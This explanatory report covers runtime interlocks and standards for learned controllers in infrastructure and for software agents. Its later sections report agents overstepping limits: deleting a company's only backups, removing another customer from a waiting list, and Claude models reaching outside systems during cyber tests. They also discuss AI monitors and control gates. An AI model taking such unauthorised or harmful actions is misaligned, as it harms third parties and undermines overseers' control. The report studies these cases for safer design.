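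Older standards mostly discourage AI in safety functions. The software tables in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, for example, advise against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. BSI, the British standards body, says that existing functional safety standards do not fully cover AI in safety-critical systems, which makes it hard for industry to adopt.

ISO and IEC began to fill the gap in 2024 with the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469. India's edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), reproduces it unchanged. The report sorts uses of AI into four main levels. At level A, the AI is part of the safety-related system. At level B, engineers use it only to develop that system. At level C, it is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. At level D, it is kept separate and its behaviour is controlled so that it cannot affect the safety function.

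A learned controller behind an interlock matches the report's example of level C, an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. It may look like level D because it runs on separate equipment.

The difference matters because the report also divides AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for class I, class II needs additional methods, and nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods for class III. At level D, a developer can use existing standards whatever the class, and the AI may keep learning in operation. At level C, the report allows learning only during development and offers no solution for class III. A deep neural network will usually be class II or III, so a company with a large learned controller has a strong reason to argue for level D.

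The best argument for level D is probably that the interlock meets the accident target even if the controller makes constant demands on it. The demand rate then affects the safety claim only through wear. If the owner relies on the controller making only one demand in ten years, level C is the right classification.

The report also describes monitors, backup controllers and supervisory limits much like those in the Simplex and filter designs. The monitor may use AI, but the developer then has to justify the monitor's independence from the main system. The Bureau of Indian Standards warns that limits can be so tight that the learned controller merely imitates the limiter and gives the owner no benefit.

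Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, criticizes TR 5469 for containing only guidance and no requirements that anyone could comply with, although courts may still treat it as the profession's view of good practice. He also objects that TR 5469 describes AI as a store of knowledge that ordinary software consults to make a prediction. An adaptive flight controller instead sends commands to the engines and control surfaces and receives feedback on their effects through the sensors.

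After a 1989 accident in which a DC-10 lost all its flight controls and the crew had to steer with engine thrust, NASA flew an MD-11 in which a neural network translated the pilots' normal inputs into thrust commands. Ladkin argues that the report's considerations don't apply as they stand to this kind of controller. The published report partly concedes this in a note under its main diagram, which says the diagram leaves out feedback loops. The objection is weaker for a controller behind an interlock, because the safety claim then depends on the interlock's behaviour, and the network's behaviour affects only the demand rate.

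A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain actual requirements. Its first part covers AI inside safety functions and, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, conventional safety functions that keep an AI system safe. An interlock around a learned controller is a clear example of the second kind. The specification is still being prepared. According to ISO/IEC, the comment period on a draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026.

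The third edition of IEC 61508 will probably depend on TS 22440. The 2025 draft applies directly to class I software, but it applies to class II software only in combination with TS 22440. For class III software, its only provision is that engineers can assign a SIL to the hardware the software runs on. A company therefore could not certify a large network as a safety function, but it could still use the network as the controller and certify a conventional interlock around it.

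Railways are taking a similar approach. iTeh's *Railway Applications* describes a planned amendment to the European standard for railway software that would add guidance and examples for non-safety-critical uses of AI. A railway could then use a learned system to plan which train goes first, while a conventional interlocking determines whether the route is safe.

In aviation, SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE have jointly worked on ARP6983/ED-324, a process for developing and approving aeronautical products that contain machine learning. It mainly covers models trained on labelled examples before they enter service. The European aviation regulator, EASA, published its first detailed regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI in November 2025. It covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later.

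Neither effort yet offers a clear route to approval for a controller trained by trial and error, the usual method for learned traffic signals and many robots. Besides saving work, runtime assurance may be the only practical basis for approving such a controller, because the assessor has no recognised process to follow for the controller itself.

### Is a bounded controller a "safety component" under EU law?

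The EU AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes safety components in the management and operation of critical infrastructure, which covers road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Whether a learned controller for traffic signals falls under this entry therefore depends on whether it counts as a safety component.

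The EU changed that definition in a regulation dated 8 July 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The regulation's recitals state that the EU wanted the term to cover only AI systems that could harm the health and safety of people or property. Under the amended text, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, a component still qualifies either if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure or malfunction endangers health and safety or property. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the amendment specifies that the intended purpose must be to prevent or mitigate risks.

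A learned signal controller meant to reduce delay probably fails the first test, because the signal monitor, not the controller, is there to prevent conflicts. A recital in the original Act supports this reading by describing safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that protect people or equipment but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function, such as those that monitor water pressure. The signal monitor fits this description better than the controller does, because an intersection needs the controller to run its normal cycle but can run without the monitor until something goes wrong.

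The second test is harder to settle. A failed controller could endanger drivers by commanding conflicting greens, but a monitor limits the conflict to half a second before the lights switch to flashing red. An operator could reasonably argue that such a failure no longer endangers anyone. But a controller that sets crossing times could still injure slow walkers by giving them too little time, and the monitor wouldn't protect them because every light combination would be legal. The argument is therefore strongest for a controller that can choose only among phases with fixed, safe timings.

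Regulators or courts will have to decide whether to take the interlock into account when they judge a failure. Doing so would be more sensible, provided that the operator can prove that the interlock covers the hazard. If they ignored interlocks, companies would have no legal incentive to fit them.

According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), operators have until 2 December 2027 to prepare for the rules on Annex III systems. The rules on AI in regulated products, such as lifts, apply from 2 August 2028.

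*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the EU has moved machinery to a separate part of the Act because applying both the Act and the Machinery Regulation might have caused overlaps. Steptoe notes that the Commission must instead add the relevant AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, through acts that apply from 2 August 2028. A factory robot's learned controller will therefore need different paperwork from a learned signal controller, even if both have the same kind of interlock.

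If a controller counts as high-risk, an interlock helps its provider comply. The Act requires high-risk systems to be robust and accepts backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this. It also requires that people be able to bring the system to a stop in a safe state. But the Act has no equivalent of a SIL, so an interlock doesn't reduce the provider's other duties by any stated amount.

Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail, and a provider that follows an official one is presumed to comply with the Act. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. European Parliament Research reports that by October 2026 they had published only one of these standards, on quality management. Until the others appear, providers and regulators will have to judge for themselves how much protection an interlock gives.

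The classification is much clearer for a learned monitor. A neural network that watches for pedestrians and stops traffic to protect them is meant to prevent harm, so it meets the first test directly. A conventional signal monitor does the same kind of job but contains no AI, so the Act doesn't apply to it. A company that wants to limit its duties under the Act therefore has a legal reason, as well as a technical one, to keep learned components out of the interlock.

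## Does the pattern carry over to power, water, industrial plant and software agents?

The pattern carries over well to chemical plants and data-centre cooling, less well to power and water, and only partly to software agents. Operators can usually shut down a chemical plant or a server hall, and engineers can describe most of its dangerous states as pressures, temperatures and levels. Power and water networks have to keep supplying people while parts of them are shut down. A software agent can do serious harm with a command that nobody thought to forbid.

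### Chemical plants

In early 2022, a controller trained by trial and error ran a distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant for 35 consecutive days. The automation company Yokogawa developed it with the plant's owner, now called ENEOS Materials. The controller set valves that experienced operators had previously adjusted by hand because ordinary automatic control could not keep the liquid at the right level while making full use of waste heat. In March 2023, the two companies announced that the plant had adopted the controller permanently and that it used 40% less steam than manual operation.

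Even if the controller gave no dangerous command in those 35 days (840 hours), the rule of three supports only a rate below one per 280 hours, so the safety case for such a column has to rest on its protection system. Plants of this kind normally have a safety instrumented system with its own sensors, logic unit and valves. If the pressure rises too far, the system shuts off the column's heating steam and liquid feed, whatever the controller commands. The column then cools and can stay shut down for days. A reactor whose contents generate their own heat is harder to protect, because cutting off the feed doesn't stop a reaction already under way.

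The safety system does not prevent the controller from wasting steam, wearing out valves or making a product that fails its specification. It also cannot respond to conditions that its sensors do not measure. The US Chemical Safety Board described such a gap at BP's Texas City refinery, where operators restarting a column in 2005 filled it to about 48 metres. The level instrument covered only the bottom few metres and showed a level of about 3 metres and falling. A separate high-level alarm did not sound, and nothing shut off the feed automatically. The column overflowed, and the resulting explosion killed 15 people. A nuisance trip at a chemical plant is therefore risky as well as expensive, because the plant must be restarted afterwards.

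### Data-centre cooling

DeepMind and Google described the best-known case in 2018. Their earlier system had recommended settings for operators to apply, but the new one controlled the cooling in several Google data centres directly. Every five minutes, it read thousands of sensors and used neural networks to predict how different settings would affect energy use. It discarded settings whose predicted effects were uncertain or that broke its safety constraints, then sent the best of the rest to the data centre, where a local control system checked them again before applying them. Operators could switch from AI control to conventional rules at any time. Google reported energy savings of 12% at first and about 30% after nine months.

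Later systems have reported smaller savings:

- Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, report savings of about 9% and 13% at two commercial facilities.
- Meta reported in 2024 that a learned controller at a pilot site cut fan energy by 20% and water use by 4%.
- Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, report savings of 14% to 21% in a working data centre. They ran about 2,000 hours of tests without breaking a safety or operating limit, which supports a rate of violations below about one in 670 hours.

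The servers themselves provide the last layer of protection. A modern processor slows down when it gets too hot and switches off at a temperature fixed in its hardware, so a bad cooling command is unlikely to start a fire or destroy many machines. Stored cold water gives the fallback time to start, since a hall that produces 1 megawatt of heat takes about 35 minutes to warm 100 cubic metres of water by 5 degrees.

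The protection doesn't limit wasted energy or water, and it protects the servers by interrupting their service. An interruption is acceptable for a video site, but not for a hospital's records unless another data centre can take over.

### Power grids

A protective relay measures the current and voltage on a power line and opens a circuit breaker when it detects a fault, such as a tree touching the line. It has its own sensors and needs no command from the control room. Unlike the relay in a signal monitor, it usually has to send current to open the breaker, so a flat battery in the substation can disable it. Grid companies therefore monitor the batteries and install backup relays.

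A common type of relay trips after

t = 0.14M / ((I/Iₛ)^0.02 − 1) seconds,

where I is the current, Iₛ is the current above which the relay starts timing, and M is a time setting. With M = 0.1, the relay trips after 1 second at twice Iₛ and after 0.3 seconds at ten times Iₛ. At or below Iₛ, it never trips.

US reliability rules generally forbid relays on major lines from tripping at loads up to 150% of the line's emergency rating. The rule followed the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada, which spread partly because relays disconnected overloaded lines that had no fault. It leaves room for harm from a learned controller that decides how much power each line carries. The controller could run a line at 130% of its rating, producing 69% more heat than it would at its rating, until the line sagged into the trees. The relay would trip only after that contact caused a fault.

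Disconnecting a line puts the line in a safe state, but not necessarily the grid, as the Iberian blackout showed. Operators already calculate whether the grid would survive the loss of any single line or generator, and they could run the same check on every command a learned controller proposes. With 1,000 components and 10 milliseconds per calculation, the check takes 10 seconds. It would work as a safety filter, but it would not cover several simultaneous losses.

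Published evidence on learned grid control comes almost entirely from simulation. Diao and colleagues (2020), in *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation and Control*, went further than most by installing a learned voltage controller in the control centre of the power company in Jiangsu, China. The controller received data from the live grid every five minutes, but the published tests are calculations on snapshots of that grid, so they provide little evidence of how the controller and the relays would behave together.

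### Water

A learned controller can save energy by choosing when to pump water, or save chemicals by adjusting the dose. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Optimization of Pumps in Water Distribution Systems* (Hajgató, Paál and Gyires-Tóth, 2020) describes a pump controller trained only in simulation. *GVFs in the Real World* (Janjua and colleagues, 2023) reports the use of related methods at a working drinking-water plant, to make predictions rather than to control the plant.

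Some limits on water systems need no monitor. For example, the size of a chlorine tank can limit how much a controller adds to the water, and software cannot change that limit. Suppose a plant doses a 10,000-cubic-metre reservoir from a tank that holds 30 kilograms of chlorine and that a person refills each day. If a faulty controller empties the tank into the reservoir, the concentration rises by 3 milligrams per litre once the water has mixed. If the water already contains 1 milligram per litre, the total is 4, below the World Health Organization's guideline value of 5.

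Too little chlorine needs a different protection, because stopping the dosing pump makes it worse. The protection has to measure the chlorine and close the reservoir's outlet before untreated water reaches customers. Keeping the outlet closed is safe only while treated water is stored elsewhere. A town that uses 500 cubic metres an hour would empty a second 10,000-cubic-metre reservoir in 20 hours. The pipes would then lose pressure, and contaminated groundwater could seep in.

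Even stopping a pump can cause damage. When water stops suddenly, its pressure changes by

Δp = ρcΔv,

where ρ is the water's density, c is the speed of a pressure wave in the pipe and Δv is the change in the water's speed. With a wave speed of 1,000 metres per second, stopping water that moves at 1 metre per second produces a surge of 10 bar, enough to burst a weak pipe. In a 2-kilometre pipe, "suddenly" means in less than about 4 seconds, the time a wave takes to travel to the far end and back. An interlock on a long pipeline should therefore close its valve slowly, or the pipeline needs a tank to absorb the surge.

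Independence may be the condition that small water companies meet least often. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Many of the affected devices should never have been connected to the internet, had default passwords or none, and were not separated from the rest of the network. If the pumping limits are stored on such a device, an intruder can change the limits as well as the commands. A float switch that cuts the pump's power when a tank is full has no network connection to attack.

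### What governments advise

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which advises these industries on using AI in computers that monitor or control physical equipment. It tells operators to make sure that any process using AI can revert to conventional automation or manual control, and to set thresholds at which this happens. Operators should also update their existing safety procedures to cover the new ways an AI system can fail.

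CISA recommends limiting how much AI actively controls equipment without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It also says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. The advice is voluntary and sets no numerical reliability targets. Its main worked example is a fictional maintenance system that makes recommendations but doesn't control any equipment.

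Human approval suits a decision that can wait ten minutes, but a person cannot replace a relay that acts in 0.3 seconds. Manual control is also a limited fallback. CISA warns that people who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026) cites a SANS Institute survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. An operator whose safe state is manual control should find out how long its staff can sustain it, and conventional automation will often be the better fallback.

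Official advice in 2026 has concentrated on software agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and puts resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency.

### Why forbidden states are harder to list in software

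A software agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to reconfigure a cloud service or a company network. The signal monitor's table needs only 496 entries, but a cloud account with 100 kinds of command and 1,000 resources has 100,000 possible single actions and ten billion ordered pairs. Nobody can review a table of that size, and whether an action is harmful often depends on facts that no table contains.

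*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to free some disk space. It finds a backup folder with "active" in its name and takes this to mean that backups are still being written there, but the folder holds the only copies from which the company could restore its database. The agent is allowed to delete files there and its command is correctly written, but the command is disastrous because the agent has misunderstood the word "active".

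Al-Eryani points out about phone networks that permission depends on who is acting, so a permitted command may still be wrong for the state of the system at that moment. A compromised program can therefore keep issuing harmful commands that it has permission to issue.

Agents can also meet a goal at someone else's expense. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* describes an agent that carried out its user's request partly by removing another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded by advising people to review and approve what their agents do.

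### Using language models to check meaning

He and Yu's proposal, published in June 2026, has a panel of language models judge each change before it happens:

1. The agent submits the change, the conditions that must still hold afterwards, and a record of the evidence it used.
2. The control software scores the possible consequences and selects two, four or seven models, called validators. They come from different model families and play different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. They can read the relevant data but cannot change anything.
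3. Each validator votes. The software weights the votes by past reliability, and validators in critical roles can veto the change.
4. A gate, the only component with authority to make changes, checks that the votes are genuine and refer to this exact change and to the current state of the system.

The consequence score is

R = 1 − (1 − R₀)(1 − ηU),

where R₀ reflects how widespread, irreversible or sensitive the change is, U measures how incomplete the evidence is, and η sets how much that matters. With R₀ = 0.8, U = 0.5 and η = 1, the score rises from 0.8 to 0.9. A higher score demands stronger approval from a more varied panel.

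According to He and Yu, no change can get past the gate without valid votes, provided that every change has to go through it and nobody has stolen the keys. This part works like an interlock, but they call the assurance that the votes are right probabilistic.

The method was tested on invented scenarios. The table shows the percentage of unsafe changes each method approved and the percentage of safe changes it rejected.

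| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The agent checks its own change | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel of copies of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Varied panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| Varied panel, failures fully correlated | 8.4% | 4.1% |

The 0.3% is about two approvals in 600 trials, from 120 unsafe scenarios that each ran five times. The last row comes from a statistical simulation in which the validators tended to make the same mistakes. The panel of copies did no better than an agent checking itself, perhaps partly because the copies were of a smaller model. Copies of one model probably find the same cases hard, as the students' programs did in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

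Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 changes a day and 1% of them are unsafe. Fixed rules would let through three or four unsafe changes a day, while the varied panel would let through about one every 33 days. If the validators' failures were fully correlated, the panel would let through almost one a day. The panel would also reject about 31 safe changes a day, which someone would have to review.

The varied panel performs well for a filter but poorly for an interlock, because it misses unsafe changes 30 times as often as the interlock assumed in the first section. The scenarios also came from He and Yu's own templates and did not test physical infrastructure. The fixed rules would have done better with a longer list, although no list would have covered the misread folder name. The panel is most useful as an extra check behind limits that don't depend on anyone's judgement.

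### Hard limits that still work

**Permissions** limit a software agent more than any other control does. An agent cannot delete backups if its account lacks permission to do so. A new account should start with no permissions, just as the signal monitor's blank table forbids every pair. The cloud platform has to enforce the restriction, because the agent can ignore an instruction in its prompt. The Australian Signals Directorate also advises preventing agents from changing their own privileges or writing to the logs that record their actions.

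**Spending caps** limit damage that builds up. A cap that relies on billing data, which lags behind use, may act too late. An agent that rents 1,000 machines at $2 an hour can spend $16,000 in the eight hours before a slow billing system updates. A limit of 50 machines acts immediately and holds the cost to $2,400 a day.

**Staged release** applies a change to a few machines first. If a company has 10,000 servers and starts with 1% of them, a change that crashes servers within minutes affects only 100. Staged release doesn't help with a fault that takes a week to appear, or with a change that can only apply everywhere at once, such as closing a shared account.

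**Rollback** restores an earlier configuration, but it does not undo a data leak or recover deleted data. It can also fail if the affected machines cannot receive the correction. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million machines had crashed, and many could not start up to receive the fix.

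Some network routers solve this problem with a timer. The router applies a change, then restores the old configuration unless it receives confirmation within, say, ten minutes. If the change cuts the router off from the network, no confirmation arrives and the router recovers by itself. The confirmation should come from a separate test of the network, since an agent that misunderstood the task might confirm its own mistake.

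The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends human approval for actions that none of these limits can contain. He and Yu object that people who review dozens of harmless requests an hour start to approve them carelessly, much as the Therac-25's operators pressed the proceed key. Approval therefore works best when agents rarely need it, for example only for permanent deletions and large payments.

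In software networks, too, a safe state for one component can harm the whole system. According to Meta's account of its October 2021 outage, a bug in an audit tool let through a maintenance command that disconnected Facebook's data centres from one another. When the servers that direct visitors to the site lost contact with the data centres, they classified their own connections as faulty and withdrew from the internet. Each withdrawal was a reasonable precaution locally, but together they helped keep Facebook offline for about six hours.

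### A boundary that was not there

A limit gives no protection unless it is enforced. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The models' task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. They were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had connected them to the open internet. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards built into the released versions, so containment depended heavily on the network boundary.

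The search for incidents had a gap too. Anthropic first reported three incidents on 30 July 2026, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. That review, which relied on an AI agent, missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found the fourth incident in August while preparing records for an outside research organisation. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

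Testers could have found the misconfiguration the way a technician checks a signal cabinet, by forcing the fault. Before each run, an automatic check inside the test environment would try to contact a harmless server that the testers own, and the run would start only if every attempt failed. This tests the boundary directly, without relying on anyone's description of it. The check would not have helped in a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute because, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers there had deliberately given the model internet access. A test that requires internet access needs a short list of permitted addresses, enforced by a system the model cannot alter.

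US agencies issued voluntary advice on such tests in October 2026. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that it calls for monitoring from outside the test environment and for policies on when to shut a test down. The agencies also want executives to take part in any decision to restart, which resembles the manual reset of a latched fault. They warn against relying only on AI to monitor AI. The president of METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, told Congress that companies do almost exactly that because there is too much data for people to read. A firewall can block a forbidden connection without analysing that data.

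### The sectors compared

The table sets each sector against the five conditions for an interlock.

| Sector | Can the monitor measure the harm? | Is there a safe state? | Is there time to reach it? | Can the protection force it? | Are trips rare and cheap enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signals | Conflicting greens, but not long waits | Flashing, if drivers respond to it | Usually | Yes, by cutting lamp power | Yes, if the equipment is sound |
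| Chemical plants | Pressure, temperature and level, within the sensors' range | Usually, with heat and feed off | Usually, except in some runaway reactions | Yes, with separate valves | Often rare, but restarts are costly and risky |
| Data-centre cooling | Temperature, but not lost service | Yes for the servers, not always for their users | Usually, with stored cooling | Yes, processors switch themselves off | Only if other servers can take over |
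| Power grids | Faults on a line, but not a spreading cascade | For equipment, but not for the whole grid | For most faults, but not for a fast cascade | Yes, while the breaker's battery works | One trip usually is, many at once are not |
| Water | Level and pressure, but only some contamination | Until stored water runs out | Often hours, but seconds for a pressure surge | Yes, if the device is off the network | If rare, since sudden stops strain pipes |
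| Software agents | Spending and permissions, but not the meaning of a change | Sometimes, by pausing or rolling back | Not for leaks or permanent deletion | Only if the agent cannot change the limit | Pauses usually are, but constant approvals are not |
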